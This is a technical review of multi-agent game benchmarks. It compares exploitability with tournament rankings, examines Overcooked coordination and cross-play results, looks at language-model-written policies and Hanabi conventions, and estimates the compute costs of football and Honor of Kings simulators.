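The language models do have this kind of weakness. At points where the equilibrium policy chooses at random, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of them. Such predictability would be disastrous in rock-paper-scissors. In the generated games, the researchers calculated that a best-responding opponent could exploit it to gain about 0.02 chips a deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the top models on average, and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures are not full exploitability scores, because they assume that the model plays the equilibrium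 policy everywhere else, but they do suggest that the best models lose few chips by being predictable in games of this kind.

### The case against relying on the worst case

Most of the other 23 GENSTRAT games are too large to solve on one machine, and they include the games where the models differ most. In the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips, compared with 3.3 over all 50. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that matches between models are the only feasible test for games too large to solve. Researchers working on football and Honor of Kings also have to compare agents through matches, because nobody can calculate an exact measure for those games.

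The other objection is that a worst-case measure doesn't reward beating weak players by as much as possible. One of the generated games has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. The other player has the jack or the king, and at equilibrium always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times out of 13. A bet is then a bluff 9 times out of 22, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding.

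In the tournament, almost every player who bet had the king, so GPT-5.4 did well to fold the queen. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium and bluffed with the jack against Llama, which called every time, so each bluff lost six chips. Astra's rating for this game was −0.95, but it met few opponents, so the low figure could be due to chance.

The equilibrium guarantee still held. A player who always calls also pays whenever the other player has the king, and over many deals this makes up for the failed bluffs. But someone who knew Llama's habit would have stopped bluffing and earned more. The models in GENSTRAT couldn't learn this habit because they had no memory of earlier deals. In Game Arena's poker matches, models could see up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent, including both players' cards.

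Playing to exploit an opponent is risky, and the rock-paper-scissors policies make the risk easy to measure. The half-rock policy is the same as playing the equal mix three quarters of the time and rock the rest. Against the scissors bot, it earns a quarter of what "always rock" earns, and it is a quarter as exploitable. More generally, *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent. According to *Poker Arena* (2026), researchers on games with hidden information have long treated approaching equilibrium and exploiting opponents as complementary aims, and have studied how to seek extra winnings while limiting the possible loss.

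An agent that adapts can do better than any fixed mixture, since it can play safely until it has evidence of a weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that considers previous hands. It practised against a varied pool of weak opponents and learned to exploit both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of weak play without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. An equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit an agent's habits, so a harder test would be an opponent that pretended to be weak and then changed its play once the agent had adapted.

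GENSTRAT measures exploitation separately. It had language models write complete playing programs, then tested other models against them. On five solved games, it scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best. When shown the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1. Without it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Llama scored 0.53 either way. The stronger models could therefore work out how to beat a known opponent almost perfectly, and they scored lower in the other test because they didn't know the opponent's strategy. Neither exploitability nor a league table would separate the ability to beat a known opponent from the ability to beat an unknown one.

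### What would settle a claim of strength

A researcher can show that one agent is better than another just by running enough matches between them, with seats or sides swapped. To show that an agent is the best in a field, the researcher should publish the result of every pairing as well as the average, so that readers can see whether one very weak entrant decided the ranking.

To show that an agent can beat opponents in general, its developers need to test it against opponents they didn't use in training, at several skill levels and trained with different methods. Fixed bots are still useful because they don't change, so people can compare results from different years. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that comparisons over time become difficult when companies withdraw old models from a league. They also played their chess models against several levels of Stockfish, a conventional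 chess engine, to relate the ratings to an outside scale.

Before researchers claim that an agent is hard to beat, they should try to beat it. In small games they can calculate exploitability exactly, and also report the agent's winnings against a range of weak players, which exploitability doesn't measure. Rudolph and colleagues found that tournament rankings closely matched exploitability, which is some reason to trust tournaments in games too large to solve.

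The best available test of how much the winner could lose in those games is to repeat the experiment with A and B. The researcher freezes the agent, trains new opponents against it, and reports their best result and how long they trained. The researcher should also check that the same method can beat an agent with a known weakness, because otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the attackers were weak. Samvelyan and colleagues tested TiZero against existing policies, from positions they chose. They did not train a new opponent to beat it over a full match. The Go result suggests that such an opponent wouldn't have to be a good all-round player.

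## What failing with a new partner shows about coordination

In Coordination Ring, one of the Overcooked-AI kitchens, two cooks travel around a ring and have to agree on a direction. Agents that trained separately often score poorly there in cross-play, but the score alone doesn't show why. They may follow incompatible conventions, so that one goes clockwise, the other anticlockwise, and they block each other. Or each may meet situations that never came up in its own training, such as a plate on an unusual counter, and not know how to respond.

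The two explanations call for different remedies. An agent that fails in unfamiliar positions needs practice in a wider range of positions, which it could get without training with a new partner. An agent whose convention clashes with its partner's will fail however much it has practised, unless it can work out what the partner is doing and adjust.

Carroll and colleagues designed most of their kitchens to make either movement or strategy hard to coordinate. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that Overcooked-AI is a suitable test because both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty can only come from the partner's behaviour. That rules out missing information as a cause of failure, but a partner can cause trouble by following a different convention or by leaving things in odd places, and this argument doesn't distinguish between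 the two.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that unusual game states explain most of the failures. They played with the agents the Berkeley team had put online. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could confuse the agents just by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents then stood in a corner, and others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again, although they had learned every step needed to make another soup.

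### A game that only looks like a coordination problem

Gessler and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Button Game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the pet is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees the bulbs but not the pet. Both players receive 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

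If Alice presses button 3, for example, bulb 6 lights up for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice prefers, so Bob can guess correctly whoever plays Alice.

Ten pairs of agents trained in self-play. Each pair came to rely on particular buttons and played perfectly together, but the agents failed when they changed partners. A Bob who has only seen bulbs 6 and 7 has had no reason to learn what bulbs 0 and 1 mean. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, guessed correctly with every partner.

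Varied practice would not produce such a player in the two-button matching game described earlier, because no single choice matches every stranger. Gessler and colleagues reserve the term "true coordination challenge" for incompatible conventions like these. Self-play agents score badly in cross-play in both games, so a low score alone doesn't show which kind of game they are playing.

### Starting from other pairs' positions

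Gessler and colleagues tested which kind of problem the kitchens pose by training agents in unfamiliar positions but not with unfamiliar partners. In each of ten rounds, ten PPO agents first played with one another, and the program saved every tenth position in a buffer. Each agent then trained with its own copy, starting every game from a position drawn at random from the buffer. Ten other agents trained for the same number of steps in ordinary self-play.

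| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Buffer self-play | Buffer cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
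| Sum of gaps | | | 285 | | | 128 |

(The published gaps don't always match the rounded scores exactly.)

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely due to agents having seen too few positions. The buffer cut the total gap across the five layouts from 285 points to 128, or by 55%, so "largely" is accurate only if it means a little over half. The buffer removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination and 58% in Counter Circuit, but only 40% in Coordination Ring, where the remaining gap of 71 points is larger than those in the other four layouts combined.

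Practising from the buffer also made agents better with their own copies, which widens the gap between self-play and cross-play again. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198, but self-play scores also rose by 55 points. Comparing the new cross-play scores with the ordinary agents' self-play scores supports the paper's claim better, because the total shortfall is then 51 points, 82% less than the original 285. Varied practice therefore brings agents most of the way to the old self-play standard when they play with a new partner, but they still score well below what they now achieve with their own copies.

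The remaining loss is largest on Coordination Ring, where we would expect conventions to clash. Gessler and colleagues think this layout has two equally good strategies, whereas most of the layouts have few alternatives. But we can't attribute all of the 71-point loss to conventions. Some of the buffer agents discovered a more efficient way to play and scored around 300 when paired with copies of themselves, so pairing them with less skilled agents may also have lowered the score.

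The buffer may have made the agents more robust and also given them a shared convention, which would favour the other side of the argument. No two agents trained together, but all ten drew on the same saved positions. If most agents happened to travel clockwise, most positions would show cooks partway through a clockwise trip, which could have nudged the other agents in the same direction. Researchers could check this by training two groups with separate buffers and pairing agents across the groups.

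Cross-play scores also depend on how researchers train the agents. In the state-blocking study by Kang and colleagues, plain PPO scored 200 in self-play on Forced Coordination, almost the same as here, but only 10 in cross-play, compared with 138 here. A low score is therefore not a fixed property of the kitchen.

### Why full visibility and fixed rules weaken the test

Gessler and colleagues also object to the original kitchens on theoretical grounds. A cook who sees everything can work out the pair's best plans from the current position alone, without remembering earlier events or learning anything from the partner. If the partner does something unexpected, the cook can look at the new position and plan again. Two such cooks fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. In the ring, a cook who sees the other take a first step clockwise knows which way to go.

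The fixed rules are another weakness because they allow the same shortcut as a deterministic football match. If every game also starts from the same position, two agents can learn a list of moves and carry it out without looking at the kitchen, so hiding most of the kitchen would not affect their play.

This second argument applies to agents that train together. A new partner won't follow the list, so the test doesn't become easy. But agents can get a perfect score in training without learning to attend to a partner, and then fail the test for that reason.

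### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 in response. It hides information that one cook needs and changes it from game to game. Each dish takes three ingredients, and the program picks the recipe at random. An indicator shows the recipe only to a cook standing near it. In the experiments, agents started from random positions and saw two squares in each direction.

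The right dish still earns 20 points, but the wrong one now loses 20. Without this penalty, a cook who couldn't see the recipe could ignore the partner, deliver the two possible dishes in turn, and keep the points for the right ones. With the penalty, this strategy earns nothing on average.

The environment has three classes of task, each with a simpler and a more complex kitchen. In Grounded Coordination, one agent sees the recipe and the other has to cook it. The informed agent can press a button that briefly displays the recipe and deducts 5 points. The button works with any partner because its meaning is built into the game. Agents that train together can avoid the deduction by inventing a code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter, but a new partner won't understand it.

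Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the agents receive a signal when a delivery succeeds. Suppose there are two recipes, and the informed agent always puts down a different ingredient for each. The cook can guess which recipe the ingredient stands for, deliver a dish, and find out whether the guess was right. A wrong guess loses the pair 20 points, but they can then use the code for the rest of the game. An agent that sticks to the code it learned in training can't adapt like this.

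In Demo Cook, which has no button or feedback, the informed agent can hint at the recipe by putting a correct ingredient in the shared pot, and the partner has to recognise this as a hint.

Ordinary self-play agents did very badly in cross-play, where they were paired with new partners. In the simpler Test-Time kitchen, they averaged 145 points with their own copies and −81 in cross-play, which is worse than two cooks would score by doing nothing. Practising from a buffer of positions raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, but left it below zero in all four Grounded and Test-Time kitchens.

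Gessler and colleagues take this as evidence that the new tasks require more than experience of many positions. The evidence is reasonable, but the buffer was less suited to these tasks because a saved position records where the ingredients are, not what the agents had seen before. The agents also start each game with an empty memory, so they didn't practise with the histories they would have met with a new partner.

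The researchers also tried other-play, which trains agents to keep cooperating when equivalent things, here the recipe ingredients, are swapped. Agents then gain nothing from a code that relies on an arbitrary choice of ingredient. Cross-play scores improved in most kitchens but never exceeded 62. The method also requires someone to specify in advance which things are equivalent, and this differs between layouts.

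Limiting an agent's view also makes coordination harder when its partner walks out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate where its partner is and what it will probably do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, each with its own preferences, the agent averaged 126 points on a ring-shaped layout, compared with 77 for the best of six other methods. On a layout called FC, it scored 25 and the runner-up 24, a difference well within the margin of error. Tracking an unseen partner evidently helps on some layouts, but it is a different skill from agreeing on what a signal means.

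### Policies written by language models

Gessler and colleagues expected their tasks to require new algorithms, but *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 30 November 2026) reports much better results with general-purpose language models. Each model wrote its policy as a computer program, using a standard coding tool such as Codex or Claude Code.

The model received a description of the game and instructions to write a policy that would cooperate well with independently written ones. It had two hours and no access to the internet or the game's source code. It could run games in which the policy played with itself and then revise it, but it couldn't test the policy with any of the others. The finished policy then played without further help from the model.

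For each model, the researchers ran the process six times in separate sessions, wording the instructions differently each time. They then paired the six resulting policies with one another for 1,024 games per pairing. The table shows the average cross-play scores.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
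| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The coding agents lead on all six layouts. On the wide Test-Time layout, Fable 5.1 scored 218, compared with 23 for fictitious co-play, the best earlier method there. Its score with an independently written partner was also higher than the 194 that ordinary self-play agents scored with copies of themselves.

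Less capable models did worse. On the same layout, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 67 when paired with a copy of itself and 4 in cross-play. Even Claude Opus 5, which did well elsewhere, fell from 209 to 120 in cross-play.

The programs show how the policies handle unfamiliar partners. GPT-6 Astra wrote one for the simple Grounded kitchen in which the informed agent watches the pot and presses the button when a new dish is due or the cook has added the wrong ingredient. The agent also estimates how fast the cook works, to avoid incurring the button's penalty too often. In the ring kitchen, another Astra policy first holds up the required ingredient. If nothing happens for 40 steps, it treats the signal as having failed and uses the button instead.

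Testing and revising usually helped. Chirra and colleagues compared three models on ten tasks, and in all 30 cases the final policies had higher cross-play scores than the first ones the model submitted for testing. But GPT-6 Astra still beat the best earlier learning method on nine of the ten tasks when it had to write a policy in a single reply, without running anything, so much of its advantage must come from what it had learned before it saw the game.

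### Memory and shared background

The models may have read about OvercookedV2, so Chirra and colleagues asked them to name the six layouts, describe the coordination problem in each, and draw the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any layout or describe any of the problems. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six and earned about a third of the marks for describing the problems and their solutions. None of the four models tested drew any kitchen exactly.

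These checks are more reassuring about Astra than about Fable, which holds the record of 218. Astra's 177 is the better figure for the wide Test-Time layout because it is less open to this objection, and it is still far above 23. The questions don't completely rule out an effect of memory, since a model may have absorbed something from its training that it can't recall when asked.

The researchers also designed two new layouts, which no one could have memorised beforehand, although the rules of the game were the same. On one, Block Grid, PPO agents averaged 90 in self-play and 31 in cross-play, while Astra's policies averaged 74 and 66. PPO agents therefore scored higher when paired with copies of themselves, but Astra's policies lost much less when paired with a new partner.

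Separate runs of one model aren't very independent. They share the same training, so they may choose the same habits without any special skill at coordination. One experiment suggests that shared training doesn't fully explain their compatibility. When asked to maximize self-play score instead, the stronger models produced policies that scored higher in self-play but dropped more in cross-play. The policies became less compatible even though the models' shared training hadn't changed.

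Policies written by different companies' models also worked together, beating the best earlier cross-play scores on OvercookedV2. Astra and Fable were the best pair, though some pairs did noticeably worse than each policy did with its own copy. This is stronger evidence than a test between six runs of Astra, but models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they cooperate with strangers. That is a fair reply if the aim is to work with people, but the study didn't test the OvercookedV2 policies with people.

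### Good cross-play with the wrong partners

The same study includes the card game Hanabi, with partners that no language model had written. One group of bots had learned from recorded human games. The Will-Hanabi bot follows the H-group conventions, a written set of rules that many human players use to interpret hints. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Policy | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
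|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the H-group conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's policy | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The PPO agents cooperate almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, but they are nearly useless to the Will-Hanabi bot. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which limits what they can read into each other's past actions, have the same problem with this bot. Cross-play scores between training runs can therefore be high because a method leads every run to the same habits. A low score shows that a method's agents can't cooperate even with each other, but agents with a high score may still fail with other partners.

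The last row combines both approaches. A neural network trained in self-play with an additional penalty for departing from the moves that Fable's program would have made:

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss.

The program supplied the conventions, and the skill came from billions of steps of practice. Because the program and the bot had the same rulebook, their high score shows that the program could follow an agreed convention. That is useful with people, but easier than working out a stranger's convention during a game.

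### One model directing both cooks

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) also describes its cooking benchmark as a test of two-player coordination. A vision-language model directs both cooks in 20 three-dimensional kitchens. It receives a separate request for each cook's next action, with a labelled picture of the kitchen and a list of orders. The game pauses while the model decides. The five models tested completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders, and GPT-6 Astra completed the most. A simple scripted program that knew the exact location of everything completed 21.3%.

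These scores measure something different from the coding agents' scores, which look better. The same model makes both cooks' decisions, which this report calls self-play, so the two cooks are likely to interpret a situation in the same way. Each request also includes what the other cook is doing and which square it is heading for, so the model doesn't have to infer its partner's intentions. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test reasoning about an independently controlled partner.

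A low score on DuoCook also doesn't necessarily mean that the cooks got in each other's way. Between 15% and 50% of the models' commands named an impossible action or the wrong square, often because the models misread the picture or the state of the kitchen. Claude Opus 5 completed only 8.8% of orders, although its programs reached 197 in cross-play on the simple Demo Cook layout. DuoCook tests whether a model can plan two people's work from pictures. Researchers could test coordination between agents by putting a different model in charge of each cook and leaving out the information about the partner's plans.

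### Unfamiliar kitchens

If unfamiliar positions cause much of the trouble, training in many kitchens should help agents cooperate with new partners, even if they only practise with themselves. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, beginning with a simple game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares. They lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points a step while they stand on different green squares.

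Agents trained in self-play on one version of the grid settled on who would take which square, and failed with partners that had settled on the opposite. Fictitious co-play did better on that grid but failed when the squares moved. Jha and colleagues then trained agents in self-play with random positions, leaving out the original grid. When tested on the original grid with new partners, these agents scored 0.931 out of a maximum of 1. A perfectly adaptable agent would score 0.955, because it needs three steps to reach its square and then earns 2 points a step for the other 97, making 191 of a possible 200.

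Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained agents in these kitchens and kept the five original layouts for testing. On average, the agents cooperated better with new partners on the original layouts than specialists that had trained there for just as long. On 100 new kitchens, specialists trained with fictitious co-play or E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner, scored zero every time. The team thinks the specialists learn sequences such as walking to the third square and pressing "interact", which are useless once the pot has moved. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn one kitchen after another, is also based on the observation that small layout changes can greatly alter what an agent encounters.

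This supports the view that narrow experience causes many failures with new partners, but it doesn't rule out a role for conventions. A habit such as always going clockwise works in one kitchen and may be useless in the next, so training in many kitchens discourages arbitrary conventions as well as broadening experience. The researchers also realised that all their agents might have picked up the same habit, which would inflate cross-play scores between training runs. They therefore paired agents from different methods too, and the agents trained in many kitchens still did better.

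In tests with 80 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, generalist agents trained in many kitchens outscored agents trained by fictitious co-play, but scored less than E3T specialists trained in those two kitchens. People still rated the generalists as better partners and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the generalists gave way to people even when this lowered the score. Training an agent for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved its cross-play there but made it worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

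The kitchens in this test may not have been very new to the agents. The generator reused the wall plans of the five original layouts and moved the pots, ingredients and other objects. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object that this assumes access to the test kitchens. In their benchmark, a program builds training kitchens without using those plans. The agents are then tested in the original layouts with partners from fictitious co-play and MEP, and in 32 other kitchens with copies of themselves.

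Most methods failed under these conditions. The only combination that generalised even partly was a network divided into specialised parts and trained with PAIRED, a method in which a second program learns to design suitable training kitchens. Jha and colleagues object that the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge doesn't prevent impossible kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues deliberately leave this to the training method, but found that none of their methods could guarantee a solvable kitchen even late in training. An agent can't learn to cooperate in a kitchen where no soup is possible, so the poor results reflect badly designed training kitchens as well as the difficulty of the test.

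Varying the kitchens and the partners together during training appears to help agents work with new partners. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), the training program chooses both according to the agent's progress. The method outperformed the alternatives on Overcooked-AI and the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. Its agents also scored higher when playing with people, who found them more adaptive and less frustrating.

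## Whether larger simulations repay their cost

Overcooked-AI's kitchens take little compute to simulate. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the agent trained across varied kitchens practised for three billion steps. Kurach and colleagues measured Google Research Football at about 140 million steps a day on a six-core machine. At that rate, three billion steps would take about three weeks, not counting time spent on learning. Researchers disagree about whether they learn enough from simulated football to justify the extra time.

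Lin and colleagues, who trained TiZero, argue for using the full football match. It combines ten cooperating players, an opposing team, chance, rare rewards and thousands of steps, and they know of no other research environment that does so. Small games such as tic-tac-toe leave out long-term planning and physical uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also regard the short Academy scenarios as drastically simplified versions of football.

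The case for small games is that researchers can run them many times and work out what went wrong. The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues took 7,000 training runs. If each had taken 12 hours, as a run of the full football match does on a large server, one such server would have needed nine and a half years to finish them.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mini Honor of Kings* that researchers without large computers can't use large games, and that the cooperative games in OpenSpiel and PettingZoo are so easy that they don't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. The second criticism applies more to Pistonball, which PPO plays perfectly, than to games like Hanabi.

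### What a training run costs

The table converts published training times into core-hours (one processor core working for one hour). Most of the runs also used graphics cards, which the core-hours don't include.

| Task | Cores | Time | Core-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Honor of Kings, with a graphics card | 4 | 13.2 hours | 53 | Scores levelled off |
| Football, one learner, 500 million steps | 6 | 3.6 days | 510 | Simulation only, no learning |
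| Mini Honor of Kings, no graphics card | 40 | 15.4 hours | 620 | Scores levelled off |
| Honor of Kings, one against one | 128 | 6.2 hours | 790 | Beat the built-in bot |
| Football, ten learners, 100 million steps | 128 | 12 hours | 1,500 | Won 45% to 60% of matches against the bot |
| Honor of Kings, three against three | 64 | 54.3 hours | 3,500 | Beat the built-in bot |
| Football, TiZero | 800 | 45 days | 864,000 | Beat the earlier football agents |

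These totals are rough. Song and colleagues list 128 processors for their football server in one part of their paper and 200 in another, and the larger number would raise the total to 2,400 core-hours. Lin and colleagues also mention "about 40 days" for TiZero. The results differ too, since beating a bot is a different goal from training until scores stop improving.

Simulator speed explains only part of the compute an experiment needs. Football runs at about a million steps per core-hour. Honor of Kings Arena produces 4.34 million samples an hour on ten cores, or 0.43 million per core-hour, and Mini Honor of Kings produces about 0.5 million. If the two teams count samples the same way, the small version is hardly faster than the original. It takes little compute because the task is short. Liu and colleagues trained each algorithm for 10,000 episodes of up to 150 steps, or at most 1.5 million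 steps.

Learning also takes time. With ten learners, the football server ran about 65,000 steps per core-hour, roughly a fifteenth of the speed of the simulation alone. A faster football engine would therefore not speed up training by the same factor.

Of the five environments, Overcooked has gone furthest toward fast simulation. JaxMARL, a library of multi-agent environments rewritten for graphics processors, includes a version of it, so one graphics card can simulate thousands of games at once. JaxMARL has no version of Google Research Football.

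### What 45 days of football bought

Training on ten levels of increasing difficulty quickly brought TiZero's agents to just below the strength of the hard built-in bot. They spent the rest of their training playing against earlier versions of themselves.

This second stage alternated between two kinds of practice. In one, the agents played the most recently saved version 80% of the time and older versions the other 20%, so that they learned to beat the strongest opponent so far. In the other, they played against the whole collection, and the program chose each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the current agent's chance of beating it. An opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so the first comes up 25 times as often. This was meant to keep the agents from forgetting how to beat old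 opponents while they learned to beat new ones.

Lin and colleagues tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The hard bot scored 24.9, the Kaggle winner WeKick 30.9 and TiKick 37.2, while TiZero levelled off at about 45. TiZero matched the hard bot early, so most of the 45 days of training went into improving beyond that level.

The long run shows that the whole system works, but not which parts were necessary. The team did not repeat the run with one part missing, which would have tested this, but instead tested the parts on small games. They compared their joint limit on policy changes with MAPPO in a kitchen game and some particle games, using six random seeds and the same desktop computer. For football, they report that the joint limit reduced graphics memory use from 196 gigabytes to 121. They tested the two kinds of self-play on tic-tac-toe and four-by-four Connect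 Four. Combining them produced faster learning and stronger final play than either alone.

These tests are useful, but tic-tac-toe has few strategies for an agent to forget. A schedule that helps there might have little effect in football, or a much larger effect. Even the strongest advocates of the full match used small games to explain their result.

Small games can also show why an algorithm fails. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* begins with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C once. They receive a reward of 8 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 6 if both choose C. After the agents have learned, the researchers swap the rewards for A and C. A weighted version of QMIX found the best choice before the swap but didn't switch to C afterwards, because it had kept track of only one best joint action. The proposed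 method also keeps estimates for the next-best actions and switches quickly.

Each player has three choices, so a reader can check the whole explanation by hand. The game doesn't indicate how often this problem matters in practice, so the researchers then tested the method on StarCraft and Google Research Football.

### Which football scenarios researchers use

Most researchers who use the football engine avoid the full match. Song and colleagues found in 2023 that most multi-agent studies tested their algorithms on one to five Academy scenarios, and that some researchers created their own. Three papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. *SLICR* and *Generalized Intention Modeling* use lone attackers, and *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses three short attacks. Three papers are a small sample, but in none of them do the agents have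 to defend, keep a lead or play for more than a few hundred steps.

These studies therefore use a rich simulator for a fairly small task. They keep the random bounces and rare goals but lose the long-term planning that was one of the main reasons to use football. This may be sensible for testing how agents explore, which is the subject of the episodic-memory paper, but the results are weaker evidence of whether a method can play a full match.

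The short scenarios are also less comparable across papers than you would expect from their shared names. The next table shows win rates (%) for QMIX and QPLEX, a more flexible relative, in the benchmark by Song and colleagues and in the episodic-memory paper.

| Scenario | QMIX, 2023 | QMIX, 2026 | QPLEX, 2023 | QPLEX, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 86.9 | 30.2 | 81.9 | 10.9 |
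| Counterattack, easy | 57.5 | 17.0 | 43.3 | 10.2 |
| Counterattack, hard | 56.3 | 25.6 | 33.8 | 10.0 |

The lower 2026 results reflect differences between the studies, not worse algorithms. In the 2026 study, agents received rewards only for goals, while Song and colleagues also used checkpoint bonuses and found that these generally helped. The 2023 figures are the highest averages reached at any time during training, while the 2026 figures are final win rates. The observations also differ, and those in the 2026 study describe the hard counterattack with 34 numbers, too few to give the positions of all 22 players.

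QMIX beats QPLEX in all three scenarios in both studies despite their different settings, but the size of the gap changes. The new method in the 2026 paper wins 94.5% of attacks in the three-against-one scenario, and MAPPO won 90.0% in 2023, but a reader can't conclude from these two numbers that the new method is better.

### Fighting a dragon instead of another team

Mini Honor of Kings keeps the game's engine and heroes but removes the opposing players, turrets and soldiers. By default, five heroes attack a single monster, the Dark Dragon, and try to do as much damage as possible before time runs out. The dragon follows simple rules with a good deal of randomness. Each hero has 13 actions and observes six numbers, which give the position and health of the hero and the dragon. Skills aim at the dragon automatically.

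Liu and colleagues tested six learning algorithms and a hand-written set of rules in seven settings. The table shows the average damage in five of those settings for two of the algorithms and the hand-written rules.

| Heroes | QMIX | MAPPO | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 15, normal attacks only | 11,562 | 9,187 | 12,313 |
| Level 15, with skills | 25,571 | 19,545 | 28,133 |
| Level 15, with skills, five copies of one hero | 15,606 | 13,769 | 18,131 |
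| Level 4, with skills | 8,709 | 7,261 | 15,556 |
| Level 4, with skills and equipment | 408,239 | 221,668 | 500,000 |

The rules beat every learning algorithm in all seven settings. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the environment is hard enough to be useful, even though it takes little computing power to run. But the agents can't see their teammates' positions or remaining health, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such simple observations may have held the algorithms back. Giving the agents more information would show whether the main problem is cooperation or missing information.

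The replays did show one failure of cooperation. Zhuang Zhou, a support hero, kept his distance and did no damage while the other four heroes fought. Because the team shares its reward, he was still rewarded for their work, like the full-back who runs in circles while a teammate scores.

The environment can't replace Honor of Kings Arena as a test of competitive play, since the dragon doesn't learn. But its map editor lets researchers run some of the controlled experiments that they can't run in the Arena. They can change a hero's level, skills or equipment, or the dragon's health, and keep everything else the same. The first two rows of the table compare the same heroes at the same level, with and without their skills.

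### A more detailed football simulator

R2D-RL, by Qin and colleagues, makes the RoboCup 2D simulator usable with current learning software. Every player runs as a separate program with its own estimate of where the ball and the other players are. A single match therefore needs a server, 22 player programs, a coach, a trainer and a program that connects them to the learning algorithm.

Researchers can choose between two sets of actions. In one, an agent picks an action such as "direct pass" or "dribble left", and code from HELIOS-base, an established rule-based team, works out the movements. In the other, the agent chooses to turn, dash, kick or catch, and sets the angle and power.

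This detail slows the simulation. Twelve matches running in parallel on 32 cores produced 427 steps a second when the agents chose actions at random, or about 48,000 steps per core-hour. Google Research Football is about 20 times as fast, although the two measurements come from different computers. With MAPPO learning at the same time, the rate fell from 427 to 155 steps a second.

After 30 million steps, Qin and colleagues tested the agents in full matches against HELIOS-base. Each result below is an average over three training runs, or over three sets of matches for the random players.

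| Players | Actions | Average goal difference |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | High-level | −12.7 |
| MAPPO | High-level | −12.8 |
| Random choices | High-level | −19.5 |
| QMIX | High-level | −22.8 |
| ParaDQN | Low-level | −26.2 |
| Random choices | Low-level | −31.2 |

IPPO is PPO applied to each player separately, and ParaDQN chooses an action together with its angle and power. In 150 test matches, MAPPO scored two goals, IPPO scored three, and QMIX and ParaDQN scored none. The goal differences therefore mostly measure how many goals each team conceded rather than how well it attacked.

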